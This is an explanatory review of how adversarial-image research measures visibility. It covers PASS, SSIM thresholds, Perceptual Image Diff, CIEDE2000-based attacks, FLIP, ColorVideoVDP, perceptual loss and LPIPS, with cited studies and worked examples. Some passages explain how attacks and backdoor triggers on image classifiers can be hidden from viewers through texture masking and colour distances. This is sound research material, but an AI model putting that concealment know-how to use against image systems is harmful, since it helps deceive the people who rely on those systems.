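For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Rozsa and colleagues made 300,000 hot/cold images and kept the roughly 250,000 with a PASS above 0.99. They added these to the 1.28 million ordinary training images and trained GoogLeNet further, which brought its error to 30.552%. They reported an improvement of 0.000207 percentage points per added image. That figure is probably a mistake, because over 250,000 images it would come to about 52 points, implying an error above 80% before the extra training. The choice of filter is also surprising, since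 on MNIST the images with the highest PASS had been the least useful for training. They did not report a run without the filter, so its effect is unknown.

### Evidence from human viewers

Rozsa and colleagues call PASS a psychometric measure and describe it as more consistent with human perception than Lp norms. Their paper contains no human ratings to support this and relies on earlier findings that Lp norms match perception poorly and that SSIM does better. Wang and colleagues tested SSIM against people's ratings of compressed photographs. Compression blurs detail and leaves blocky patterns, whereas an attack adds whatever pattern best confuses the classifier, so SSIM's good results on compressed photographs may not carry over to adversarial images. No later study appears to compare PASS with viewers' judgments of adversarial images.

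The closest thing PASS has to support from human data is a threshold of 0.95, which comes from a small experiment on SSIM. In *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm*, Flynn, Ward and colleagues (2013) studied how far a website could compress its pictures before people noticed. They showed 30 volunteers recruited online pairs of greyscale pictures, and in some pairs one picture was compressed. The volunteers clicked "Identical" if they saw no difference or weren't sure. The table gives the share who clicked "Identical" when one picture was compressed to a given SSIM.

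| Picture | SSIM 0.92 | SSIM 0.94 | SSIM 0.96 | SSIM 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 38% | 46% | 63% | 83% |
| Swiss landscape | 61% | 68% | 86% | 64% |
| Eagle | 12% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Cracked sewage | 33% | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Apple | 58% | 63% | 79% | 96% |
| Windmill | 14% | 43% | 54% | 82% |

For each picture, Flynn and colleagues found the SSIM at which at least half of the volunteers saw no difference. This threshold was 0.92 for the landscape and the apple and 0.96 for the other four, an average of about 0.95.

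The figure therefore marks where roughly half of viewers notice a change, so it is a poor guide to what is invisible. At 0.94, more than three quarters of the volunteers could tell the eagle had been compressed, and at 0.96 half of them still could. The results are also noisy. More people noticed the change in the landscape at 0.98 than at 0.96, although the compression was milder. Flynn and colleagues call the study a pilot and suggest repeating it with more people and with colour pictures.

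### What a threshold does to a result

In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) adopted a PASS threshold of 0.95. They attacked networks that predict whether a face has each of 40 attributes, such as lipstick or a beard. They used FGSM and their own method, fast flipping attribute (FFA), which pushes the network's score for one attribute towards zero. They also reported the share of correct predictions that each attack could reverse at other thresholds. A threshold of 0 accepts every image that changes the prediction, however bad it looks.

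| Network and attack | τ = 0 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean loss, one direction, FGSM | 41.8% | 26.5% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Euclidean loss, one direction, FFA | 47.2% | 38.1% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Softmax loss, many small steps, FGSM | 88.5% | 78.5% | 67.5% | 21.9% |
| Softmax loss, many small steps, FFA | 80.5% | 80.4% | 78.4% | 64.8% |

The two kinds of loss are different ways of training the networks. In the last two rows, which attack looks stronger depends on the threshold. FGSM reverses more decisions when all images are counted, but FFA reverses more at a threshold of 0.9 and almost three times as many at 0.99. A success rate under PASS therefore means little without its threshold, just as accuracy under attack does without ε.

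In the same paper, Rozsa and colleagues also looked for small changes to faces that would correct the networks' wrong decisions instead of causing them. They call faces that can be corrected this way natural adversarial images. With one direction of change and a threshold of 0.95, FFA corrected 72.6% of the wrong decisions by the networks with Euclidean loss. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowered the share only to 68.5%, so this finding is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

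Rozsa, Rudd and Boult had already warned in their 2016 paper that τ may vary with the network and the dataset. Anyone who applies PASS to new images therefore has to find a threshold, and the sound way to do so is to show the images to people. A pixel budget has the same drawback but takes far less computation.

### Practical weaknesses

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) calculate PASS by converting both images to greyscale, aligning them with OpenCV (a free image-processing library), and computing SSIM on the aligned images.

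The conversion to greyscale hides changes of hue, as it does for SSIM. With the usual weights for red, green and blue (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114), a grey pixel (100, 100, 100) and a pinkish one (159, 70, 100) both convert to 100. Running SSIM on each colour channel would detect such a tint, but the scores would not be comparable with the published ones.

The alignment is a step-by-step search that can end in the wrong place. Suppose the attacker in the dark-line example moves the line by ten pixels instead of one. Small shifts to the left and right now have the same effect on the correlation, so the search has no basis for choosing a direction. Photographs usually have broader shapes that overlap even after a larger move, so the correlation can still guide the search. If the search fails, PASS comes out too low, and the image may miss the threshold even though it looks fine.

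OpenCV ends the search after a set number of steps or when a step improves the correlation by less than a set minimum. Rozsa and colleagues set these limits to 100 steps and 0.01. An adversarial image with a faint perturbation may start with a correlation above 0.99, which leaves less than 0.01 to gain, so the search can stop almost at once. Stopping early does little harm if the image hasn't moved, but after a slight rotation it could leave the images misaligned by a fraction of a pixel, enough to lower SSIM along sharp edges.

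A successful alignment can cause the opposite problem, because the formula puts no limit on H and doesn't penalize large movements. A homography can stretch a picture back into shape, so it can undo the reversed proportions that Rozsa, Rudd and Boult gave as an example of an implausible face. It can also rotate a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees, which makes it look like a 9. A search that starts from the unmoved image would probably not find so large a rotation, but then the two digits would be scored as different because of the search's limits, not because of the definition. Capping the size of the movement would be an obvious fix.

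PASS aligns the whole image with one matrix, so it can't correct for local changes such as a smile or a bent sheet of paper. It also keeps SSIM's tendency to give high scores to images of different subjects. The face swap in the previous section, which left the rest of the photograph unchanged, scored 0.95 on SSIM. Those two images are already aligned, so PASS would give them about the same score, right at the threshold for faces.

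### Later use

The University of Colorado laboratory that developed PASS was its main user and mostly used it to compare attacks. One such attack, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), extends the hot/cold idea to any layer of a network. It changes a photograph until the network's internal features for it resemble those of a chosen target. Rozsa and colleagues used LOTS to make three face-recognition systems mistake photographs of 12 people for each of about 2,600 others. They measured the quality of the altered photographs with PASS and concluded that systems that compare internal features are easier to attack, and with less perceptible changes, than a network that names the person directly.

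The second half of that conclusion rests on small differences in PASS. For the actor Ewan McGregor, the average ranged from 0.9925 in the hardest case to 0.9957 in the easiest. With more than 2,600 targets per person, even gaps this small are statistically significant, but they may not be visible. Comparisons between people are even less certain. Hugh Laurie's photograph scored only 0.9606 in one of the tests, which Rozsa and colleagues attribute to his unusually distinctive face. But each person was represented by a single photograph, and SSIM also depends on how much texture a photograph has.

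Texture had a clear effect on PASS in *Adversarial Robustness* (2017), where Rozsa, Günther and Boult tested OpenMax, a replacement for a classifier's final layer that can output "unknown". They used eight photographs, two computer-generated patterns and two images of pure random noise. The noise images had the highest average PASS after the attack, 0.999. A small change barely lowers SSIM against such a busy background, as with the gravel in the previous section. The high scores may match what people see, but they reflect the original image at least as much as the attack.

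For the eight photographs, the average PASS scores lay between 0.988 and 0.998 in every test, so they differed little between the two kinds of final layer. Success rates differed more when Rozsa and colleagues aimed directly at a label. They succeeded at least 99% of the time against the ordinary layer but only 64.5% to 91.0% of the time against OpenMax. Most of OpenMax's advantage disappeared when they imitated the internal averages it uses to represent each label.

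Outside Colorado, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) applied PASS to a different kind of attack, the backdoor attack, in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network's training so that a particular mark in a picture, the trigger, produces a label the attacker chose. Li and colleagues wanted triggers that people would overlook, so they scored them with PASS and with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features, where 0 means identical. The table compares two of their triggers with an earlier one from the Trojaning attack, which they consider easy to see. One of their triggers changes few pixels (L0), and the other limits the largest change (L-infinity).

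| Image set | Measure | Trojaning trigger | L0 trigger | L-infinity trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | PASS | 0.9610 | 0.9908 | 0.9900 |
| | LPIPS | 0.0414 | 0.0313 | 0.0295 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | PASS | 0.9543 | 0.9897 | 0.9685 |
| | LPIPS | 0.0403 | 0.0259 | 0.0228 |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | PASS | 0.8920 | 0.9614 | 0.8904 |
| | LPIPS | 0.0321 | 0.0257 | 0.0286 |

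On both sets of small photographs, the Trojaning trigger scores above 0.95 on PASS, so a mark that Li and colleagues themselves call obvious would pass the threshold used for faces. Of the new triggers, the L0 trigger has the better PASS score on all three sets. It also has the better LPIPS score on the traffic signs, but the L-infinity trigger has the better LPIPS score on the photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that people would find their triggers harder to spot than the Trojaning one, but on the traffic signs the L-infinity trigger has a slightly lower PASS score than the Trojaning trigger. They ran no test with viewers that could show which measure is more reliable.

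Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) repeat the PASS formula in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, along with a description of the hot/cold attack. Another survey with the same main title, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), suggests that a PASS threshold could filter out images with excessive perturbations and help attackers refine their methods. It describes the homography as moving the original onto the adversarial image, the reverse of the 2016 definition. Taken literally, its formula compares the original with a moved copy of itself, so any perturbation that doesn't move anything in the image would score a perfect 1. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) cites PASS as earlier work on SSIM but builds its own attack on a different variant of SSIM. *From text to multimodal* (2023), a survey of attacks on question-answering systems, still lists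 PASS among its measures, alongside SSIM.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used PASS. Neither PASS nor UQI is among the measures that Guo and colleagues list or those in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. Li and colleagues used LPIPS and PASS to measure how visible backdoor triggers are, but *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses LPIPS and plain SSIM. It counts SSIM scores above 0.49 as high, while Rozsa and colleagues required 0.95 for faces.

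## How does Perceptual Image Diff model the eye?

Perceptual Image Diff, also called PerceptualDiff, is a free program that, unlike SSIM and PASS, starts from measurements of what the eye can detect. It estimates the smallest visible change at each pixel and checks whether the actual change is larger. It then reports whether the two images look different.

### A tool for testing film software

The method comes from the animation studio PDI/DreamWorks, where Yee and Newman described it in 2004. Every night the studio re-rendered test scenes, such as a teapot under different lights, and compared the results with stored reference pictures to catch bugs in its rendering software. At first it used L2 distance, which flagged differences nobody could see, such as slightly different pixel values along an edge. Yee (2004) recalls in *A Perceptual Metric for Production Testing* that so many tests failed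 that finding the causes was almost impossible. During the production of *Shrek 2*, the new metric helped the studio find the few pieces of shading code that a change of compiler had broken. PerceptualDiff's web page, *Perceptual Image Diff*, gives the same purpose for the public version.

The studio wanted to know whether a viewer could see any difference at all, the strictest test of whether two images look the same. Neither paper compares the metric's results with viewers' judgments. Their evidence for the metric is that it made the nightly tests useful.

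### How much change each pixel can hide

The program first converts both images to luminance, the amount of light the screen gives off, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). It also converts them to CIE L\*a\*b\*, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences. L\* is lightness, a\* runs from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow.

It then measures how much detail of each size surrounds a pixel. To do so, it blurs the luminance image repeatedly and takes the differences between successive versions, a structure called a Laplacian pyramid. If G(0) is the luminance image and G(n) is the version after n blurs, the contrast at level n is

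C(n) = |G(n) − G(n+1)| / G(n+2)

Level 0 holds the finest detail, and each further level holds detail at half the frequency of the one before. The unit of frequency is cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the viewer's vision. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

Two properties of the eye raise the error that the program tolerates. One is contrast sensitivity, which peaks at about 3 cycles per degree and falls steeply for finer detail. The program divides the peak sensitivity by the sensitivity at each level's frequency to get a factor P(n), which is 1 at the peak. The other is masking, the effect that makes noise harder to see on gravel than in a clear sky. Let m be the contrast at a level multiplied by the eye's sensitivity there, so that m = 1 means detail the eye can only just detect. The masking factor is

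M = (1 + (0.0153 · (392.498 · m)^0.7)⁴)^(1/4)

This comes to about 1.2 at m = 1 and 5.0 at m = 10. The overall tolerance factor F is an average of the products of the two factors, weighted by the contrast at each level:

F = Σ C(n)·P(n)·M(n) / Σ C(n)

### The two tests

A pixel counts as visibly different if either of these inequalities holds:

|Y − Y′| > F · T(Yₐ)

s · [(a − a′)² + (b − b′)²] > F

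Y and Y′ are the pixel's luminance in the reference and the altered image, and a, b, a′ and b′ are its colour coordinates. Yₐ is the average luminance around the pixel, to which the eye has adapted. T(Yₐ) is the smallest luminance difference that an eye adapted to Yₐ can see. This threshold is about 1.1 cd/m² in surroundings of 10 cd/m² and 5.6 cd/m² in surroundings of 100 cd/m², so a change of 3 cd/m² can be visible in a dim area and invisible in a bright one.

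The factor s switches off the colour test in the dark, where the eye loses colour vision and the test had been producing false alarms. Yee lowers s gradually from 1 to 0 as the surrounding luminance falls below 10 cd/m². In *Metric*, the program's main source file, Yee, Myint and Terrace set s to 0 as soon as the luminance falls below that level. They also keep F between 1 and 10, a limit the published formulas don't include.

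The program counts the pixels that fail. By default, it declares the images indistinguishable if fewer than 100 pixels fail and visibly different otherwise.

### The same pair from two seats

How fine a picture's detail looks depends on how large the picture appears, so the user has to supply a field of view, the angle that the picture fills from left to right. For a picture w pixels wide and a field of view φ,

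pixels per degree = w / (2 · tan(φ/2) · 180/π)

A cycle needs two pixels, so the finest detail has half as many cycles per degree as there are pixels per degree. The studio measured the field of view in Hollywood cinemas and found an average of 85 degrees in the front row and 27 degrees in the back row. Yee and Newman chose 85 degrees as the more cautious setting and used a width of 1,827 pixels for film frames.

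Take a grey picture of that width whose columns alternate between pixel values 186 and 187, on a screen that shows white at 100 cd/m². The altered copy is 20 levels brighter everywhere, which adds about 12.6 cd/m² to a luminance of about 50. T is 3.1 at that luminance. A single blur removes the one-pixel stripes completely, so all of the contrast sits at the finest level. The published formulas then give these results:

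| | Front row, 85° | Back row, 27° |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per degree | 17.4 | 66.4 |
| Finest detail, cycles per degree | 8.7 | 33.2 |
| Sensitivity factor P | 1.7 | 36.9 |
| Masking factor M | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tolerance factor F | 2.5 | 36.9 |
| Largest tolerated change, cd/m² | 7.8 | 114 |
| Verdict on a change of 12.6 cd/m² | Visibly different | Indistinguishable |

Without the program's cap on F, the back-row limit would be higher than the luminance of a white screen, so no change to this picture could fail the luminance test. The cap lowers the limit to about 34 cd/m², and the pair still passes.

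The program's result for the back row is probably wrong. A viewer there could not make out the stripes but would have a good chance of noticing that the whole picture had become a quarter brighter. F depends on how fine the picture's detail is, but the program applies it to every change, including broad ones.

### Obstacles to using it on adversarial images

Sharif and colleagues suggested the program as a possible measure for adversarial images in 2018, but no published study appears to have used it that way.

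Attacks such as PGD, and the adversarial training built on them, use the gradient of the distance, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect it. Perceptual Image Diff's output is one obstacle, because the count of failed pixels and the pass or fail result change only in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could still use the program to discard finished images that fail. The source code also computes a smoother error total, but it adds up the luminance and colour differences without F or T, so it is little more than a pixel distance in another colour space. A version that added up each pixel's change as a fraction of its limit would provide a usable gradient.

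Viewing conditions are another obstacle, because an attacker who posts an image online does not know what screen people will use or how far they will zoom in. The program's manual page (Ubuntu, *perceptualdiff*) lists a default field of view of 45 degrees. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, that means 4.7 pixels per degree, as if the photograph filled a large monitor. *FLIP* (Andersson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2020) assumes a 4K monitor 69 cm wide, seen from 70 cm, which gives 67 pixels per degree. The photograph's finest detail is at 2.4 cycles per degree with the program's default, close to the eye's peak sensitivity, and at 33.5 with *FLIP*'s monitor, where the eye can barely resolve it.

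The program also has a weakness that matters more for attacks than for film frames: noise added by an attacker can mask itself. Yee's article takes the contrast from the reference image alone, but the source code uses the larger of the two images' contrasts. Suppose the original is a flat grey area with pixel value 186, and the attack adds a checkerboard of single pixels, 8 levels up and 8 levels down. Each pixel changes by almost 5 cd/m², well above T. But at the default settings and a width of 224 pixels, the checkerboard's own contrast pushes F to its cap of 10, which raises the limit to about 31 cd/m², so every pixel passes. If F came from the flat original and took its minimum value of 1, every pixel would fail.

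The 100-pixel allowance is also too large for small images. A handwritten digit from MNIST has only 784 pixels. Sharif and colleagues altered such digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels on average, and viewers then gave the original label only 3% of the time. The program would pass a typical altered digit no matter how much those pixels changed.

### Hiding changes in texture

Attack researchers have instead built parts of the same theory into distances that have gradients. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) multiplies the change at each pixel by a sensitivity, which is high where the neighbouring pixels are nearly uniform, and adds up the results. An attack that minimises this sum moves its changes into areas where pixels vary more. *IAP* (2025) uses the same kind of distance for adversarial patches, which alter only one part of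 the image.

Others estimate the just noticeable difference at each pixel and use it to shape the perturbation. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) takes its estimates from models first developed for image compression. *AdvJND* (2020) adds such estimates to attacks with an L-infinity budget. To support its claim of better concealment, it reports that a computed measure of edge directions was similar for the original and altered images.

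*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, compares a limit of this kind with an L-infinity budget. Its method makes small changes to a picture so that a search index can find copies of it more reliably. With a uniform budget of 4/255, the changes were visible in flat regions such as sea and sky. With a limit based on masking and local brightness, the changes were very hard to notice, even though the largest change averaged 14.5/255. These judgments of visibility are the researcher's own impressions of example pictures, but they fit the theory. The thesis also found that LPIPS captured the effects of masking and local brightness less well than hand-built models when the changes were this small.

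Masking only helps if the picture has some texture. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, changed FGSM so that it altered only pixels in busy areas, and tried it on 100 small photographs. By their own judgment, some images looked better than with plain FGSM. Others looked worse because they had few busy areas, so the attack made large changes to the few pixels it could alter.

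The eye is less sensitive to changes in hue than in brightness, and Ho and Wookey also tried to exploit this. When they removed the brightness component from FGSM's changes, the attack usually failed to fool the classifier. A rougher version changed only pixels whose colour channels moved in opposite directions. It covered the pictures in what they call "rainbow snow", so treating every change of hue as harmless was evidently too crude.

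### Measuring colour differences

A more careful approach uses CIEDE2000, the standard formula of the International Commission on Illumination for how different two colours look. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, were, to their knowledge, the first to optimise an attack directly against such a formula. For two pixels,

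ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)·(ΔH/S_H)]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma (how vivid a colour is) and hue. The weights S_L, S_C and S_H and the interaction term R come from large studies of human colour judgments and depend on the colours being compared. The full formula has three more constants, which are usually 1.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, whose attack can minimise CIEDE2000 or one of several other distances, give an approximate scale:

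| CIEDE2000 | Visibility |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Imperceptible |
| 1 to 2 | Visible on close examination |
| 2 to 10 | Visible at a glance |
| Above 10 | Different colours |

Zhao and colleagues illustrate how perceived differences diverge from pixel distances with a patch of vivid green (RGB 15, 240, 15). They added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel of one copy and the identical noise to the blue channel of another. The noise is visible only in the green channel, although every Lp norm is the same for both. CIEDE2000 reflects this, giving a difference of about 3.2 when green is raised by 15 levels and about 0.5 when blue is.

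PerC-C&W and PerC-AL are two attacks that use the CIEDE2000 colour distance. PerC-C&W takes Carlini and Wagner's attack and replaces the L2 distance with the accumulated colour difference, the square root of the sum of the squared CIEDE2000 values over all pixels. PerC-AL is faster. At each step, it moves the image towards the label the attacker wants if the classifier doesn't yet give that label, and towards a smaller colour difference if it does. The image crosses the boundary between the labels many times, and PerC-AL keeps the successful version with the smallest difference.

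Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The table gives the results at the largest computing budget they tried. DDN is an efficient attack that minimises L2. L2 is calculated on pixel values from 0 to 1, and L-infinity is given in levels out of 255. The last column is the accumulated difference divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) difference per pixel.

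| Attack | L2 | L-infinity | Accumulated colour difference | Typical difference per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 | 1.06 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL's largest change is more than twice DDN's, but its colour difference is about half as large. Iterative FGSM has the smallest L-infinity distance and by far the largest colour difference, because it changes pixels all over the picture.

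The two attacks that minimise L2 already produce a typical difference that is imperceptible on Rony and colleagues' scale, so there is little left to improve. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be small for small perturbations. They see more value in high-confidence attacks, which continue until the wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a wide margin. At the widest margin they tested, the typical difference was 0.80 for DDN and 0.39 for PerC-AL. Parts of a picture can differ much more than these averages, and the example images from the colour-based attacks do look cleaner. But Zhao and colleagues had no viewers rate the images, and an attack that minimises CIEDE2000 is bound to score well on CIEDE2000.

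Zhao and colleagues' attacks work best in smooth areas of vivid colour, where there is no texture to mask the changes made by texture-based attacks. Neither their attacks nor conventional ones work well in smooth areas of dull colour, such as an overcast sky. The team also combined the colour and texture approaches by giving colour differences less weight in textured areas. In their example, this moved changes out of the smooth regions.

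*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) instead uses the ordinary L2 distance in L\*a\*b\* space to save computation. Zhao and colleagues consider this distance less faithful to human vision than CIEDE2000. Researchers also use CIEDE2000 to report results. People add perturbations to their pictures to keep image generators from imitating them, and *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) lists CIEDE2000 with peak signal-to-noise ratio, SSIM and LPIPS as measures of how visible these perturbations are.

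All these uses go beyond what the formula was designed for. *ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) points out that colour-difference formulas predict differences between uniform patches, and that it is unclear how to apply them to complex images. A total computed pixel by pixel also ignores how the differences are arranged, just as an Lp norm does.

### FLIP and ColorVideoVDP

Two newer models combine colour with the spatial side of vision, and both have gradients. FLIP, from the chip maker NVIDIA and two universities, predicts the difference a person sees when flipping back and forth between two images in the same place. This is a demanding test, since flipping reveals changes that people miss when the images are side by side. FLIP first filters out detail too fine to see at the assumed distance. It then computes a colour difference E and a difference in edges and isolated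 points D for each pixel, both between 0 and 1, and combines them as

FLIP = E^(1 − D)

With E = 0.2, a pixel scores 0.2 if its edges are unchanged and 0.45 if D is 0.5. The output is a map of the whole picture, which users can reduce to a single number. Andersson and colleagues showed people alternating images and asked them to rank the maps from several metrics by how well each matched what they saw. On average, FLIP did substantially better than the others. Unlike Perceptual Image Diff, FLIP doesn't model masking, so it can overestimate changes in busy areas, where many attacks put them.

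ColorVideoVDP models masking, and detail in one colour channel can mask changes in another. It also models the display's size, resolution, peak brightness and black level, along with the viewing distance and the room light that the screen reflects. Its score is in units of just-objectionable difference, so it measures quality as well as visibility. Mantiuk and colleagues fitted it to people's ratings of distorted images and videos. They report that it predicts such ratings better than existing metrics and runs about as fast as simpler ones on a graphics processor.

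An attacker could minimise either measure by gradient descent, but would still have to guess the viewing conditions. ColorVideoVDP's ratings cover distortions from sources such as video compression, transmission errors and faulty headset displays, but none from attacks on classifiers. Mantiuk and colleagues also warn that the metric is less accurate when people's judgments depend strongly on what a picture shows, because it does not model which parts matter to a viewer.

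## What do perceptual loss and LPIPS measure?

Perceptual loss and LPIPS measure how much a neural network's internal responses to two images differ. They use patterns that the network learned to detect for another task, usually labelling photographs, whereas the models in the previous section are based on experiments on the eye. Both can be calculated without knowing the viewing distance or the screen, and both have gradients, so an attack can minimise them directly.

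### A network's internal features

A convolutional network runs small filters across an image. Each filter produces a map, or channel, with high values wherever the pattern it detects appears, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of one colour. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps to detect combinations of patterns. The maps shrink in later layers, and each position in a late layer covers a large part of the image. VGG, the network behind many perceptual losses, has 64 channels in its first stage and 512 in its last. The values in these channels are the network's internal features.

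### Perceptual loss

Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained networks to repaint photographs in the style of a painting and to enlarge small pictures. Training requires a loss, a number for how far the output is from the target, and researchers had often used pixel distances. Because pixel distances react so strongly to small shifts, Johnson and colleagues compared the features of the two pictures at a chosen layer of VGG instead. If φ(x) stands for that layer's features, with C channels of height H and width W, then

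perceptual loss = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / (C·H·W)

The four-pixel patch from earlier sections shows the effect with a "network" whose single filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The original ramp, (100, 110, 120, 130), has the features (10, 10, 10). The brightened ramp A has the same features, so its loss is 0. The broken ramp B, (110, 100, 110, 140), has the features (−10, 10, 30). Its loss is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267, although L2 gave A and B the same distance from the original.

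The example also shows that perceptual loss can miss a change to an image. A is 10 levels brighter than the original, yet its loss is 0 because this filter doesn't respond to overall brightness. A real network has hundreds of filters, but it too discards some information at each layer.

Perceptual loss discards different information depending on the layer used. Johnson and colleagues searched for images that minimise the loss at different layers of VGG. At early layers, these images were usually indistinguishable from the target. At later layers, they kept the target's content and overall layout but not its colours, textures or exact shapes. A small loss at an early layer is therefore evidence that two images look nearly the same, while a small loss at a late layer may only mean that they show similar things in similar places.

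### LPIPS, step by step

By 2018, perceptual losses were common in image synthesis, but it was unclear how well they matched human vision. To find out, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected a large set of human judgments. They also used these judgments to fit a new distance, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). The calculation has five steps:

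1. Run both images through the same network and take the features at several layers, five in the case of VGG or AlexNet (an older and smaller network).
2. At each position in a layer, treat the values in all channels as one list, and scale the list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
4. Square the results, add them up over the channels, and average over all positions in the layer.
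5. Add up the averages of all the layers.

As a formula,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ − f′ₗₚ)‖²

where l runs over the layers and p over the positions, fₗₚ and f′ₗₚ are the scaled lists for the two images, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel.

Suppose the network has one layer with two channels and two positions, and the weights are 1 and 0.5.

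| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the original | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Features of the altered image | (4, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Original, scaled to length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Altered image, scaled to length 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Difference | (0.2, −0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Difference times weights | (0.2, −0.1) | (0, 0) |
| Sum of squares | 0.05 | 0 |

The average over the two positions is 0.025, which is also the LPIPS distance because there is only one layer. Position 2 adds nothing to this distance because its features doubled in strength but kept their proportions. Perceptual loss doesn't scale the features, so it includes that change. It comes to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, a third of which comes from position 2.

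The weights are the learned part of LPIPS. They can't be negative, since a larger difference in some feature should never reduce the distance between two images. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 weights are exactly 0, including 79.7% of those in the first layer but only 27.7% of those in the fifth. Most of the first layer's channels, which respond to the finest detail, therefore have no effect on the distance.

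Zhang and colleagues released versions of LPIPS based on three networks, and distances from different versions are not interchangeable. A paper that reports an LPIPS of 0.03 should also name the network.

### The judgments behind the weights

The human data are called BAPPS, for Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. They made about 484,000 choices, taking about three seconds for each. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to keep the subject of the picture from influencing the answers.

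Some of the distortions were traditional, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, small movements and JPEG compression. Others came from 96 neural networks that the team trained briefly to reproduce images, to collect the typical flaws of such networks. A separate test set contained the output of real programs that enlarge pictures, sharpen video, add colour to photographs or generate in-between frames. None of the distortions were attacks on a classifier, so agreement with BAPPS doesn't establish how well LPIPS matches viewers' judgments of adversarial images.

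To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues calculated the LPIPS distance from the original to each of the two versions. A small extra network used the two distances to predict which version people would choose, and training adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. When two viewers disagreed about a pair, the training target was an even split.

The table shows how often several measures matched the viewers' choices. Guessing would score 50%.

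| Measure | Synthetic distortions | Real programs |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Untrained network, equal weights | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet, retrained throughout on BAPPS | 80.6% | 64.3% |
| Another person | 82.6% | 69.5% |

The column for real programs is the fairer comparison, because LPIPS learned its weights from the same kinds of synthetic distortions. In that column, LPIPS scores 15.3 points above chance, compared with 10.3 for L2 and 19.5 for another person. Nearly all of its lead over L2 comes from AlexNet's features, and the learned weights add only 0.3 points.

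A metric can score higher than a person. In the earlier example, where viewers split 80 to 20, a metric can match 80% of the votes by picking the majority's choice, but two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time.

SSIM did no better than L2 on the real programs, despite its advantage on compressed photographs. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM wasn't designed for images in which things have moved, and BAPPS contains many of those.

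Retraining all of AlexNet on the judgments raised its score on the synthetic distortions but lowered its score on distortions from real programs to below the original network's. This is a reason to be cautious about using LPIPS on adversarial images, another kind of distortion that was not in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a detection test. Viewers saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the patches were the same. Viewers answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted patches. Measures that did well on the choice test also tended to do well on this one, with a correlation of 0.928 between the scores. The researchers only checked whether each measure ranked the pairs in the right order, and did not derive an LPIPS value below which a change is invisible.

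### Why a classifier's features match human judgments

Zhang and colleagues suggest that any network that learns to predict important structure in the world will develop features that match human judgments of similarity. Networks that learned without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, matched those judgments about as well as classifiers did. An untrained network did barely better than L2, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. Networks whose features were better for classification also tended to match human judgments better.

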